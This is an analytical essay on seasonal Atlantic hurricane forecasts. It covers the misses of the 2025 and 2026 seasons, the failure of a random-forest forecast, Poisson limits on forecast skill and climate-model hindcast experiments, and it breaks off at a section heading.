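*2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) reports that about 70% of the season's activity came after the usual peak on 10 September. Colorado State University's *CSU researchers successfully predict above-normal 2025 Atlantic hurricane season* (2025) judges the team's July and August forecasts of the season to have been good. That was fair for total activity, but the team had not foreseen the lull, and a few very strong storms made up for it. The accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters understood the season.

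In 2024 and 2025, warm water seems to have been a less reliable guide than it used to be, at least for a few weeks at the peak of the season. Klotzbach told Central Florida Public Media, in *Hurricane expert breaks down factors behind unusual tropical season* (2025), that the team would consider using climate models' forecasts of wind shear instead of their forecasts of sea temperature. The team had made the change by August 2026, when the statistical models behind its forecast used predicted shear over the western Atlantic, as Gilbert reports in *2026 Hurricane Activity Forecast 60% Below Normal* (2026).

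### 2026: the right direction, but not far enough

Most forecasters correctly predicted that the 2026 season would be quiet, and why, but it was quieter than almost any of them expected. Its only hurricane, Isaias, reached hurricane strength in the second week of October. The previous latest date for a first hurricane in the satellite era was 11 September. *A powerful El Niño brought historically low Atlantic hurricane activity in 2026* (Sans, 2026) reports that the season's ACE was the second-lowest of the satellite era. *One Factor Stands Out in Making 2026 One of the Least Active* (Lowry, 2026) says that no other season in at least a century had only one hurricane.

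The season had ten named storms and one hurricane, which became a major hurricane. NOAA's May and August ranges both contained the counts of named storms and major hurricanes, but the total hurricane count fell below both ranges. ACE also fell below both, at about 20% of the 1951–2020 median, compared with forecasts of 45–115% in May and 30–90% in August.

Forecasters foresaw a strong El Niño, but its final strength was harder to predict. As early as April, Colorado State University expected a "robust El Niño" to dominate the season. NOAA said after the season that it had accurately predicted the very strong El Niño months in advance. In August, it had given a 90% chance of at least a strong El Niño at the peak of the season but only a 48% chance of a very strong one, though some runs of its climate models showed a record event. Lowry writes that by autumn the El Niño had become the strongest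 ever recorded, stronger than even the most extreme spring predictions.

Forecasters who expected fewer hurricanes came closer, as the probability of one or none at each forecast rate shows:

| Forecast for 2026 | Hurricanes | Probability of one or none |
|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona, April | 9 | 0.1% |
| Colorado State, April | 6 | 1.7% |
| Colorado State, June | 5 | 4% |
| Colorado State, August | 4 | 9% |
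| Middle of the range in past strong El Niño seasons | 3 | 20% |

Measurements of the atmosphere, which don't depend on how many storms happened to form, make a rate below three or four hurricanes more likely, although bad luck at that rate could reasonably explain the hurricane count alone. Lowry reports that wind shear over the Caribbean averaged 37 knots in August and September, compared with a 30-year average of 25 and a previous record of 30, set in 1979. Sinking air and high pressure also dominated the tropical Atlantic, and the disturbances coming off Africa were weak, which Lowry attributes partly to El Niño as well.

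Ten named storms formed, about as many as the nine Colorado State had forecast in August, but they hardly ever strengthened. The team had expected four of the nine to become hurricanes. If each of the ten storms had a four-in-nine chance of becoming a hurricane, independent of the others, the probability of one or none doing so would be only 2.5%. Tropical Storm Dolly, for example, got its name on 27 August and was a remnant a day later, after it ran into strong wind shear.

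By August forecasters were less uncertain about the strength of El Niño than about how the Atlantic would respond to one stronger than any in the data. In *CSU Forecast for 2026 Hurricane Activity*, Klotzbach, Bell and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were "extremely confident" of a strong event at the season's peak. NOAA's August outlook had warned that a record event might have different effects from earlier ones, not just larger ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer counts only six El Niños of comparable intensity between 1950 and 2025, so forecasters had little data for estimating even the usual effect of a strong El Niño.

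Forecasters got the 2026 season wrong partly because they underestimated El Niño in spring. In August they probably still underestimated how much wind shear it would cause, and bad luck may have added to the error.

### Why the University of Arizona forecast a busy 2026

*Forecast of the 2026 Hurricane Activities over the North Atlantic* (Davis and Zeng, 2026) got the direction wrong. It predicted 20 named storms, 9 hurricanes, 4 major hurricanes and an ACE of 155, and gave each a range with a probability of about 70%. All four outcomes fell below their ranges.

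Davis and Zeng used a random forest, a machine learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past seasons into groups by whether a measurement was above or below some threshold, then predicts the average outcome of the group that the new season falls into. The two inputs were the European Centre climate model's predictions of summer sea temperatures in the tropical Atlantic and in the central Pacific.

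A method based on decision trees can't extrapolate. The predicted Pacific temperature for 2026 was higher than any in the model's data, but a tree can only group that season with the past seasons when the Pacific was warmest. The effect of El Niño therefore stops growing in the forecast once the Pacific temperature passes the highest threshold.

The second weakness was probably the way the forecast used Atlantic temperature. The model predicted one of the warmest Atlantics in its data, which led the random forest to forecast a busy season. But the rest of the tropics was also very warm, and a method that uses only the Atlantic's own temperature can treat general warming as if only the Atlantic had warmed.

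Davis and Zeng themselves called the prediction of an active year surprising. They compared 2026 with 2023, when an El Niño coincided with a very warm Atlantic and 20 named storms formed. They noted that in 2026 the Atlantic was closer to its normal temperature and the El Niño was stronger. Both differences should have led to a lower forecast than for 2023.

The method had done well in tests. For each of the 18 seasons from 2008 to 2025, Davis and Zeng trained it only on earlier seasons, and it missed the number of hurricanes by an average of 2.2, compared with 2.8 when the average of the previous five seasons was used as the forecast. In 2026 the method missed by eight. The Pacific was predicted to be warmer in 2026 than in any of the test seasons, so the tests could not show how the method would perform under those conditions.

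Colorado State's machine-learning climate model, which simulates winds instead of sorting past seasons into groups, correctly indicated a quiet year, so the failure isn't evidence against machine learning in general.

### How far a single season can settle the cause

Explaining a season afterwards is much easier than forecasting it. The atmosphere has so many features that some will have been unusual in any year when a forecast fails. Colorado State named four plausible reasons for the lull of 2024, but it is hard to know how much each contributed, or how often the same conditions have occurred without a lull. The search for predictors in hindcasts has the same weakness.

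People also investigate misses more closely than successes. If the late storms of 2025 had not formed, forecasters would have pointed to the dry air and troughs of early September as a major reason their total was wrong. Because the total was right, those conditions appear in the record as an oddity of a successful forecast. A fair test of a diagnosis has to include all seasons, as Zhang and colleagues' test of wave breaking did.

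Forecasters could eventually find out whether a predicted average was wrong by counting hurricanes in similar seasons. Suppose they predict an average of four hurricanes for very strong El Niño seasons and the true average is two. After six such seasons, they would have about an 84% chance of detecting the error, if they accept a 3% risk of a false alarm. Six El Niños of comparable strength occurred between 1950 and 2025, so observing six more could take another 75 years.

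## How random variation limits any forecast of a count

If storms form independently of one another, a forecaster who knew the exact rate for every season from 2000 to 2026 would still have had a skill score of only about 0.38 for named storms and 0.33 for hurricanes, because chance would account for the rest of the variation. These limits are rough estimates. Colorado State's August forecasts scored above both, so either the forecasters had some help or storms do not form entirely independently.

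### Splitting the variance

Counts vary from season to season partly because the rate changes and partly because of chance. The two contributions add up:

variance of the counts = variance of the rates + average variance of the counts around their rates

For a Poisson distribution, the variance around the rate equals the rate. Averaged over many seasons, that is simply the mean count, so

variance of the counts = variance of the rates + mean count

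A forecaster who predicts the exact rate every year therefore has a mean squared error equal to the mean count. Someone who predicts the long-term mean every year has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the counts. Putting both into the formula for the skill score gives

skill ceiling = 1 − (mean count ÷ variance of the counts)

Suppose half of all seasons have a rate of 10 storms and the other half a rate of 20. The mean is 15, and the variance of the rates is 25, because each rate is 5 away from the mean. The variance of the counts is 25 + 15 = 40, and the ceiling is 1 − 15/40, or 0.63. If the rates were 13 and 17 instead, the ceiling would be 0.21. When underlying conditions differ little between seasons, even a forecast based on perfect knowledge of those conditions would have a low score.

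The outcomes for 2000–2024 in NOAA's verification table, with the totals for 2025 and 2026 added, give these figures:

| 2000–2026 | Mean | Variance of the counts | Variance of the rates | Typical departure of the rate from its mean | Skill ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named storms | 16.0 | 25.6 | 9.6 | 3.1 | 0.38 |
| Hurricanes | 7.4 | 11.0 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 0.33 |

The variance of named storms is slightly higher here than the 24.7 used to score the forecasts because the sum of squared differences from the mean is divided by 26 instead of by the number of seasons, 27. Dividing by 26 corrects for having calculated the mean from the same seasons.

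A ceiling of 0.38 for named storms also means that no forecast could be expected to correlate with the outcomes at more than about 0.61, the square root of 0.38.

Chance alone does not account for the errors in Colorado State's early forecasts. They typically missed the underlying rate by about four storms, but the rates seem to have varied by only 3.1 storms, so forecasting the same number every year would have come closer to the true rates.

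A perfect forecaster's score depends on the baseline. It would have been 0.76 against the 1950–2000 average of 9.6 named storms, which had a mean squared error of 65.6 over these seasons. For seasons from 2010 on, it would have been 0.44 against the mean of the previous ten seasons. A group that reports a score of 0.5 against an old average may therefore have scored well below what was possible.

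Chance affects ACE even more than it affects the count, although the formula for counts doesn't apply to ACE. If storms are independent and each one's ACE is random, the variance of the season's total is the rate multiplied by the average squared ACE of a storm. A few strong, long-lived hurricanes dominate that average. The National Hurricane Center's *North Atlantic Tropical Weather Summary (2026)* (2026) lists ten storms with an ACE of 0.4 to 7.2 each, and Isaias alone supplied more than a third of the total. With that mix of storms and a known rate of ten, chance would typically move the count by 32% and the ACE by 46%.

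### How uncertain the ceiling is

Twenty-seven seasons give only a rough estimate of a variance. If the counts are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval for the ceiling runs from about 0 to 0.67 for named storms and from about 0 to 0.64 for hurricanes. A ceiling of 0 would mean that the rate never changed and there was nothing to forecast. El Niño's effect shows that the rate does change, but the counts alone barely show it. A constant rate would produce a variance at least as high as the observed one in about 3% of 27-season records for named storms and 5% for hurricanes.

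Most of the excess variance comes from 2005 and 2020. Without those two seasons, the named-storm counts have a mean of 15.0 and a variance of 12.5, so they vary less than they would if storms formed at a constant rate, and the formula gives a negative ceiling. This treatment is unfair, because removing the two highest values lowers the variance of any sample, but the estimate of 0.38 still depends largely on those two years.

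A longer record gives a much lower ceiling for hurricanes. Webber (2025) reports a mean of 6.42 and a variance of 7.16 for 1950–2024, which puts the ceiling at 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0 to about 0.37. A constant rate would produce a variance that exceeds the mean by at least this much in nearly a quarter of 75-season records, so the excess is weak support for Webber's inference that hurricanes cluster in certain years. The longer record should have the higher ceiling, because it includes both the quiet decades before 1995 and the active ones since. Its lower ceiling suggests that both estimates are very imprecise.

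### A model that reaches the limit

Another way to look for the limit is to see whether models stop improving as they get near it. *Modeling North Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Counts Directly From Sea Surface Temperature Maps* (Wesley, Mann and colleagues, 2025) did this using named-storm counts from 1880 to 2019 that Vecchi and Knutson had corrected for storms early observers missed.

Their baseline was an existing model with three inputs: the temperature of the tropical Atlantic where most major hurricanes develop, an El Niño index, and the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that influences storm tracks. The model is a Poisson regression, in which the rate for a season is

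λ = exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃)

where the x's are the three inputs and the β's are weights fitted to past seasons. The exponential keeps the rate above zero and makes the influences multiply. A warm Atlantic might raise the rate by a certain percentage, for example, and El Niño lower it by another.

Wesley and colleagues measured performance by mean absolute error, the average size of a miss. They split the 140 seasons into five consecutive blocks of 28 and predicted each block from the other four. Long blocks reduce the leakage between neighbouring years that makes some hindcasts look more accurate than they are. The three-input model missed by an average of 2.46 storms, with a standard error of 0.10.

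They then calculated how small the average miss could be. Take a forecast of z storms. If the true rate is λ, the expected miss is

the sum over every possible count y of |y − z| × P(y)

where P(y) is the Poisson probability of y storms. The true rate is unknown, so they chose the rate that makes this sum smallest. The result is the lowest average miss that anyone forecasting z storms could hope for, which is about 2.5 storms when z is 10. To get a single figure for the whole record, they needed to know how often a very good model would forecast 8 storms, or 10, or 15. They assumed that its forecasts would be distributed like the observed counts, and averaged the minimum over those. This gave a lower bound of 2.51 storms, so the three-input model had already reached it.

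If the bound is right, adding information should not help. Wesley and colleagues tried two ways of adding it.

One approach was to give a model the temperature of the whole ocean. Eight monthly maps, each with about 8,800 points, provided roughly 70,000 possible inputs for about 140 seasons. An ordinary regression with that many inputs could fit the past perfectly and predict nothing. The model was therefore an elastic net, a regression that penalizes large weights. One part of the penalty pushes the weights of uninformative points to zero, and another gives similar weights to points whose temperatures rise and fall together. The penalties also keep the predictions too close to the average, so a second regression rescales them. The elastic net had an average miss of 2.49 ± 0.14 storms, about the same as the three-input model. It put most of its weight on the tropical Atlantic during the season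 and a negative weight on the equatorial Pacific, so it largely selected the inputs that forecasters already used.

The other way was to let the inputs interact, so that El Niño, for instance, could matter more when the Atlantic is cool. Of six product terms, five made no difference or made the predictions worse. The sixth, the product of the El Niño index and the North Atlantic Oscillation, reduced the average error by 0.03 storms. That gain was consistent across the five blocks, but with six terms to choose from, chance alone would produce one as consistent about one time in 20. Products of a wider set of ten inputs added nothing else of interest.

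### Why that model is not a forecast

The three-input model reaches the bound with information that nobody has before the season. Its Atlantic temperature is the average for August to October, its El Niño index comes from the following December to February, and its North Atlantic Oscillation index runs until the following March. The elastic net that matched it used ocean temperatures from August to the next March.

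When the elastic net used ocean temperatures only from December to April, before the season, its average miss rose to 2.78 ± 0.12 storms. An earlier version of the paper, *Bound on forecasting skill for models of North Atlantic tropical cyclone counts* (2024), gave 2.81 ± 0.24 for its pre-season model. The small difference from 2.51 corresponds to a larger error in the rate, because independent errors combine through their squares. At a rate of 10 storms, a typical rate error of 1.5 storms raises the average miss only from 2.5 to about 2.8.

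Mann's group has also used the three-input model to issue forecasts each spring since 2009, which Mann, Seidenstein and Kozar (2026) list. To make a forecast in April, the group assumes that the Atlantic's current departure from its normal temperature will last through the season, takes El Niño from climate models, and assumes an average North Atlantic Oscillation. In 2026 this gave a forecast of 9.7 storms, or 11.1 with a milder El Niño and 8.0 with a stronger one.

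| | Average miss (named storms) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Three inputs, measured during and after the season, 1880–2019 | 2.46 | 2.51 |
| Elastic net, temperatures during and after the season | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Elastic net, temperatures before the season | 2.78 | 2.51 |
| Three inputs, forecasts issued in spring, 2009–2026 | 4.7 | about 3.2 |

The bound is higher for 2009–2026 because those seasons averaged 16 storms, and random variation in a count grows with its average. Even so, the issued forecasts missed by about 1.5 storms more than the bound. Their mean squared error was 36, compared with 26 for predicting the period's average every year. The 2024 forecast contributed about a third of the forecasts' error. The model predicted 33.1 storms that year, but 18 formed. The Atlantic was extremely warm that spring, and the model's exponential form magnifies the effect of extreme inputs.

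Ten storms formed in 2026, almost exactly as forecast, but that accuracy was partly luck. Even when the true rate is exactly 10 storms a season, only one season in eight has exactly 10.

### Is the bound in the right place?

Wesley and colleagues' bound of 2.51 is probably slightly too low because they calculated it from observed counts. Those counts include chance, so they vary more than the rates a perfect model would forecast. The smallest possible miss grows roughly with the square root of the forecast, so it rises more slowly at higher numbers, and its average is lower over widely spread counts than over more tightly grouped forecasts. The 2024 version of the paper checked this by using the model's own predictions instead of the observed counts, which raised the bound to 2.57. The three-input model then beats the bound by about one standard error instead of half of one, which is still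 well within what chance could produce.

"Reaching the bound" also leaves some room for improvement. If the model's true average miss were 2.66, two standard errors above the measured value, its estimate of the rate could still be off by about one storm in a typical season. The cross-validated error may also be slightly too low, because earlier work chose the three inputs from ten candidates using much of the same record.

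The old storm counts could also make the model look more accurate than it is. The correction for missed storms adds an estimated average to each early season's count, but the number actually missed varied by chance. The corrected counts are therefore probably less random than the true ones were, and a model could beat a Poisson bound without predicting hurricanes any better.

Wesley and colleagues tested whether the noise was Poisson by adding up

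(observed count − predicted rate)² ÷ predicted rate

over all seasons. If the noise is Poisson, each season contributes about 1 on average. The result was fully consistent with that (p = 0.84). If this is the usual probability of a larger total, the scatter was actually about 12% below its Poisson value. But 140 seasons can't measure the scatter precisely. The standard error is also about 12%, so noise a fifth larger or smaller than Poisson could easily pass.

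They also checked whether one season's errors were related to the next season's, and found a correlation of 0.11, which could be chance. *Poisson Count Time Series* (2023) found very little correlation between successive Atlantic counts from 1970 to 2022. These results support treating seasons as independent of each other, although they don't show that storms within a season are independent.

### Storms that cluster or crowd one another out

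The Poisson distribution would be wrong if one storm made another more or less likely. The ceiling then changes to

1 − (c × mean count ÷ variance of the counts)

where c is the variance around the rate divided by the rate. For Poisson counts c is 1. Storms that come in bunches push it higher, and storms that hinder one another push it lower. For named storms from 2000 to 2026, the effect is large:

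| c | Lowest possible mean squared error | Skill ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 12.8 | 0.50 |
| 1 (Poisson) | 16.0 | 0.38 |
| 1.2 | 19.2 | 0.25 |
| 1.6 | 25.6 | 0 |

Storms do cluster in time. *A retrospective on the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season* (2025) describes three clusters of activity that season, separated by long quiet periods. Strong disturbances developed in September and October when large weather patterns that travel around the tropics were favourable. In 2026 Fay, Gonzalo and Hanna all formed between 19 and 28 September, after more than two weeks without a new storm.

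Storms can cluster within a season without making the season's total more variable. If they arrived in bursts of four, and the number of bursts followed a Poisson distribution, the variance would be four times the mean, or 64 for an average of 16 storms a season. The actual variance is 25.6, and some of that comes from changes in the rate. Favourable and unfavourable weeks probably offset each other in part over the six months.

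Storm counts could also vary less than a Poisson distribution implies. Many Atlantic hurricanes start as disturbances that leave Africa at fairly regular intervals, and there is a limit to how many can become storms. If 60 disturbances cross the Atlantic every year, each with the same chance of developing, and an average of 16 become storms, the variance is 60 × 16/60 × 44/60, or 11.7, which is 27% below the Poisson value. Hurricanes may also hinder later ones by stirring up cold water.

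Researchers can measure this more directly with climate models than with observations, because they can run the same season repeatedly under the same ocean conditions and see how much the count varies. The real Atlantic gives only one count for each set of conditions. Levin, Vecchi and Villarini (2026) report in *Large climate model ensembles reveal underdispersion in seasonal Atlantic tropical cyclone counts* that simulated counts vary less than Poisson-distributed counts would. Simulated storms may be more regular than real ones, so this doesn't settle the value of c for the Atlantic. But it is the most serious challenge to the Poisson ceiling, and it implies that the true ceiling is higher.

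Statisticians who doubt that counts follow a Poisson distribution often use the negative binomial. *Simple yet effective* (2024), a comparison of models for yearly hurricane counts, considers both. The negative binomial has an extra parameter that lets the variance exceed the mean. It can't make the variance smaller than the mean, so it doesn't help if hurricane counts vary less than a Poisson distribution implies.

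### Could an undiscovered driver raise the ceiling?

Discovering a previously unknown influence on hurricanes would help forecasters get closer to the ceiling of 0.38, but would not by itself raise it. The influence already affects the observed counts, so the formula includes its effects in the variance of the rates.

Wesley and colleagues argue that if the counts are independent Poisson draws, refining the statistical models further will not reduce their error on new seasons, because the remaining errors are no larger than chance would produce. That inference fails if the random variation is smaller than Poisson. Suppose the rate is 10 storms and the random variance around it is only 8. An unknown driver that typically moves the rate by 1.4 storms would add a variance of about 2. The total variance would then be about 10, the same as for a Poisson distribution with that rate, so comparing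 the errors with Poisson chance would not reveal the driver.

The evidence that existing models have explained everything except the random variation in hurricane counts depends on knowing how large that variation is. Wesley and colleagues say that the counts could violate the independence assumption in ways their simple tests would miss, and that finding out how could lead to better models. They also caution that the record is short and that climate change may be altering the relationships it contains.

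A forecaster could get below the floor by predicting individual storms instead of the rate, because what counts as chance depends on the information available. But a season's count may depend on very small differences in wind speed. The threshold for a named storm is 34 knots. Four of the ten named storms of 2026 never exceeded 40 knots, and Dolly peaked at 35. Nobody can predict in May whether a storm like that will just reach the threshold in late August, even from slow-changing ocean conditions.

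### How the August forecasts got below the floor

Colorado State's August forecasts of named storms had a mean squared error of 12.0 from 2000 to 2026, as calculated earlier from the same table. Taken at face value, that is better than the Poisson floor of 16.0 for a full season, which is the error expected from someone who knew every rate exactly.

Most of the difference comes from storms that had already formed. In an average season the third named storm forms around 3 August, according to the National Hurricane Center, and several recent seasons started faster. Colorado State University's *Atlantic Basin Seasonal Hurricane Forecast for 2024* (2024) counted 4 storms already formed and predicted 19 more, and the university's *Atlantic Basin Seasonal Hurricane Forecast for 2025* (2025) counted 4 and predicted 12 more. The early counts were higher in 2005 and 2020. If three or four of the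 season's 16 storms have usually formed by the time of the forecast, only 12 or 13 are still uncertain, and the floor also falls to 12 or 13.

This makes the August error about equal to the floor, but it would still mean that the forecasters knew the storm rate for the rest of the season almost perfectly. They can't have, because conditions in September surprised them so often.

The result for hurricanes is harder to explain this way. Colorado State's August forecasts had a mean squared error of 5.8, compared with a full-season floor of 7.4. The first hurricane of an average season doesn't form until about 11 August, so subtracting the hurricanes that have already formed lowers the floor by less than one, which still leaves it above the forecasts' error.

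Luck is one explanation. Even if the forecasters had known the remaining rate perfectly, their mean squared error for named storms would vary by about 3.5 from one 27-season period to another. If they typically missed the rate by two storms, their expected error would be about 16.5, and they would have had roughly a 15% chance of scoring 12.0 or lower. The record is compatible even with a typical rate error of nearly three storms.

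The other explanation is that the noise is smaller than Poisson. If c is 0.8, the floor for the storms still to come is about 10, so the forecasters could have missed the rate by about 1.4 storms without having been lucky. An error of that size seems realistic for an August forecast.

The other two groups' results do little to separate these explanations. For named storms, NOAA's August forecasts had a mean squared error of 12.9 from 2001 to 2024, and Tropical Storm Risk's had an error of 14.1 from 2000 to 2024. Both are below the full-season floor, but the groups tend to miss in the same direction, so if one was lucky, the others probably were too. The storms already counted explain most of the gap for named storms, and some mixture of luck and smaller noise probably explains the rest.

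The August scores therefore don't refute a ceiling, but they make it unlikely that noise is much larger than Poisson. If c were 1.2, the floor for the remaining storms would be about 15, and the forecasters would have needed considerably more luck to get these scores.

### The narrowest possible range

Chance also limits how narrow an honest range can be, even for a forecaster who knows the rate exactly:

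| Known rate | Shortest range that contains at least 70% of outcomes | Share it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4–9 | 75% |
| 11 | 8–14 | 71% |
| 16 | 12–20 | 74% |
| 20 | 15–24 | 74% |

In May 2026 NOAA predicted 8 to 14 named storms with 70% confidence. No narrower range would reach 70% at a rate of 11, so NOAA allowed for almost no error in the rate itself, although nobody yet knew how strong El Niño would become. If NOAA's estimate of the rate was typically off by two storms, the range would contain about 64% of outcomes. With a typical error of three storms, it would contain 57%, and NOAA would have needed a range of about 7 to 15 to reach 70%.

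The same test applies to any range with a stated probability. The last column of the table below gives the highest coverage each range could have with Poisson noise, calculated at the rate that suits the range best. For the August forecasts, the calculation includes only the storms still to come. *The tropical Atlantic remains quiet* (Norcross, 2026) notes that two had already formed.

| Forecast of named storms | Range | Stated probability | Highest possible coverage |
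|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA, May 2025 | 13–19 | 70% | 62% |
| University of Arizona, April 2026 | 17–23 | 71% | 57% |
| NOAA, May 2026 | 8–14 | 70% | 71% |
| Colorado State, August 2026 | 7–11 | 68% | 66% |
| NOAA, August 2026 | 7–13 | 70% | 79% |

The University of Arizona's range for storms was much too narrow for its stated probability, and its forecast of 20 storms was far too high. Its range of 7 to 11 hurricanes was also too narrow, because the stated probability was 67% but a range that wide could contain the actual count at most 60% of the time.

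Jacksonville Today's *NOAA lowers hurricane forecast even further as El Niño ramps up* (2026) shows that NOAA's August range was as wide as its May range, though forecasters knew more by then. The calculation suggests that this width was right in August but too narrow in May, when it left no room for a typical error in the forecast rate. By August, two storms had already been counted and fewer were still to come, so chance took up less of the range and left room for a typical rate error of about two storms.

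NOAA's May ranges have therefore held surprisingly often. In the 12 seasons since 2009 whose exact ranges appear in the earlier table, a forecaster whose range was always centred on the true rate could have expected about 67% of the named-storm counts to fall inside. NOAA matched that, with 8 of 12. But over all 18 seasons from 2009 to 2026, its May midpoints had a mean squared error of 23.4, compared with the 16.1 expected from random variation alone. The gap suggests that the midpoints typically missed the true rate by 2.7 storms, and errors of that size would be expected to leave less than 60% of counts inside the ranges. With so few seasons, one or two lucky outcomes could explain why NOAA did better than that. So could random variation somewhat smaller than the Poisson distribution implies, in which case NOAA's ranges are less overconfident than they look.

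## Climate-model experiments on how much can be known in advance

When researchers start a climate model around 1 July and test it on several decades of past seasons, its storm counts typically correlate with the actual Atlantic counts at about 0.7. A correlation of that size explains about half of the variance, roughly what the Poisson calculation allows for the same years. Some well-known experiments scored much higher, but part of their advantage disappeared when their developers added a few more seasons. Nearly all of this evidence comes from hindcasts.

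### Signal and noise in an ensemble

To estimate how much of a season is predictable, researchers use an ensemble, a set of runs of the same model from slightly different starting conditions. Small differences in the atmosphere grow quickly, so after a few weeks the weather differs from run to run. The ocean changes more slowly and stays similar in all of them. If El Niño increases wind shear over the Atlantic, it does so in most of the runs.

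Suppose five runs of one season produce 9, 12, 10, 14 and 10 storms, and five runs of another produce 16, 19, 14, 18 and 18. The averages are 11 and 17. The difference between them is mostly signal, the part a forecaster could predict. The scatter within each season is noise, because nobody can know in advance which run the real season will resemble.

Mei, Kamae and colleagues (2019), in *Variability and predictability of North Atlantic hurricane frequency in a large ensemble*, ran an atmospheric model 100 times with the observed sea temperatures of 1951–2010. Averaging n runs divides the variance of the noise by n, and they concluded that 20 runs are enough to isolate the effect of sea temperature on the number of hurricanes.

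The perfect-model test uses an ensemble to estimate how good a forecast could be. Researchers set one run aside, treat it as the real season and forecast it with the average of the others. They repeat this for every run and every season. The model can't be wrong about the physics of its own runs, so the errors come only from noise. If signal accounts for a share p of the variance in a single run's counts, the expected correlation between that run and the average of n others is

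p ÷ √(p + (1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.4, the correlation is 0.55 for 5 runs and 0.61 for 20. It can't exceed 0.63, the square root of p, however many runs there are.

A perfect-model test measures how predictable the model is, and the real Atlantic may be more or less predictable. According to the review *Recent Progress in Understanding and Predicting Atlantic Decadal Climate Variability*, such tests consistently found that the Atlantic's large-scale circulation was predictable about a decade ahead, but their estimates of how far ahead surface climate could be predicted ranged from one year to several decades.

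Estimates also differ on how much of the variation in Atlantic storms is noise. *On the Seasonal Forecasting of Regional Tropical Cyclone Activity* (Vecchi, Delworth and colleagues, 2014) cites an atmospheric model in which runs with identical sea temperatures typically differed from their average by 1.7 hurricanes a year. The real Atlantic averaged 6.4 hurricanes a year from 1982 to 2011, and in a Poisson distribution with that average, the typical difference would be 2.5. The skill ceiling for those seasons is about 0.70 if the noise is 1.7 hurricanes a year, and 0.34 if it is 2.5.

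*Internal variability of North Atlantic tropical cyclones* (2014) reran the 1998 season in a regional model, counting storms that grew from African disturbances. Random variation in the count was about two fifths of the total observed variability. If "variability" here means variance, forecasts could explain at most about 60% of it. About half of the randomness came from how often disturbances occurred and developed, and the rest from whether young storms with warm cores became tropical cyclones. But Mei and colleagues found more random variation in their model than in observations, so models can't yet provide a reliable number to replace the Poisson assumption.

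### Hindcasts that start in July

The simplest experiments don't simulate the ocean. Chen and Lin (2014), of NOAA's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, used an atmospheric model called HiRAM with grid cells about 25 km wide. They measured how far sea temperatures were from normal at the start and kept that difference constant until 1 December. They ran the model five times for each season, starting one day apart from 27 June to 1 July. For 1990–2010, the simulated and actual numbers of hurricanes had a correlation of 0.88.

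Vecchi and colleagues used FLOR, a model from the same laboratory. It simulates both the ocean and the atmosphere, with atmospheric grid cells of about 50 km. They started 12 year-long runs on the first day of every month from 1981 on, which let them compare forecasts started in January, April and July.

*Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity* (Zhang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physics with machine learning. It calculates large-scale winds from physical equations and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid, such as thunderstorms. Zhang and colleagues ran it 20 times for each season from 1990 to 2023, starting on 1 July and again holding the sea temperature's departure from normal constant. The correlation between predicted and observed values was about 0.7 for the number of storms and 0.68 for ACE.

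| Atlantic hindcasts | Grid | Runs per season | Seasons | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRAM, hurricanes | 25 km | 5 | 1990–2010 | 0.88 |
| HiRAM, hurricanes | 25 km | 5 | 1990–2013 | 0.72 |
| FLOR, all storms | 50 km | 12 | 1981–2014 | 0.60–0.75 |
| NeuralGCM, all storms | about 150 km | 20 | 1990–2023 | about 0.7 |

The choice of seasons affected the scores at least as much as the choice of model. When Zhang and colleagues tested NeuralGCM on 1990–2010 with five runs, its correlation was between 0.74 and 0.87, close to HiRAM's. When they tested it on 1981–2014 with 12 runs, the correlation was between 0.67 and 0.76, about the same as FLOR's.

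NeuralGCM's main advantage is that it needs little computing power. It simulates 100 days in about eight minutes on a single graphics processor, which makes large ensembles practical. But its test was not fully independent, because the developers trained the main version on weather from 1979 to 2017, which includes 28 of the 34 test seasons. The training used periods of five days or less, so the network did not learn directly how a whole season develops. Still, only the six seasons from 2018 to 2023 were entirely outside the training data, too few to measure its skill.

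Machine-learning climate models have almost no track record yet in issued seasonal hurricane forecasts. The model Colorado State consulted in April 2026 correctly pointed to a quiet year, but that is only one season.

### Giving the model the real ocean

Researchers can find out how much of a hindcast's error comes from the ocean by rerunning the model with the sea temperatures that actually occurred. Chen and Lin did this for three seasons that followed their original test:

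| Hurricanes, July–November | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Simulated with starting departures held constant | 9.2 | 4 | 7 |
| Simulated with observed sea temperatures | 11.6 | 9 | 9.8 |

Using observed sea temperatures corrected the 2012 hindcast, because the Atlantic had warmed after the start date, but it made the other two worse. In 2013 the model produced almost eight hurricanes too many, far more than random variation of about 1.7 could explain, so it must have missed something other than sea temperature. Chen and Lin suggested aerosols or the interaction between air and sea. Another candidate is breaking waves in the jet stream, which other researchers blamed for the quiet season.

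The result for 2020 was the opposite. NeuralGCM's hindcast missed about half the storms, mainly because it produced none in the Caribbean and the Gulf of Mexico. The same model had successfully simulated storms there in an earlier experiment that used observed sea temperatures. Better ocean forecasts would therefore improve some hurricane forecasts considerably but make others no more accurate.

The models must also respond correctly to the ocean. Doane-Solomon, Befort and colleagues (2022), in *The link between North Atlantic tropical cyclones and ENSO in seasonal forecasts*, examined this in six European forecasting systems. They used hindcasts from the start of June for 1993–2014, with 15 to 40 runs per season and grid cells of 32 to 110 km. All six systems produced fewer Atlantic storms during El Niño.

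For each degree of warming in the central Pacific, the number of storms fell by about 1 to 2 in most of the models, compared with 2.5 to 3 in the real Atlantic. The correlation between El Niño and storm numbers was still stronger in the models, because the researchers averaged each model's runs. Averaging removed much of the noise, so El Niño accounted for more of the remaining variation than it does in the real record, which is a single run with all of its noise.

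The six systems were less accurate about where storms go. In real El Niño years, activity fell in the central Atlantic and the Gulf of Mexico but rose in the eastern Caribbean, and none of the models reproduced that increase. Their average storm counts ranged from 2.9 to 18.1 a season, compared with 14.5 in a reconstruction of past weather. Forecasters can rescale an average that is too high or too low, but a misplaced response to El Niño is harder to correct.

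### What a forecaster can't know in April

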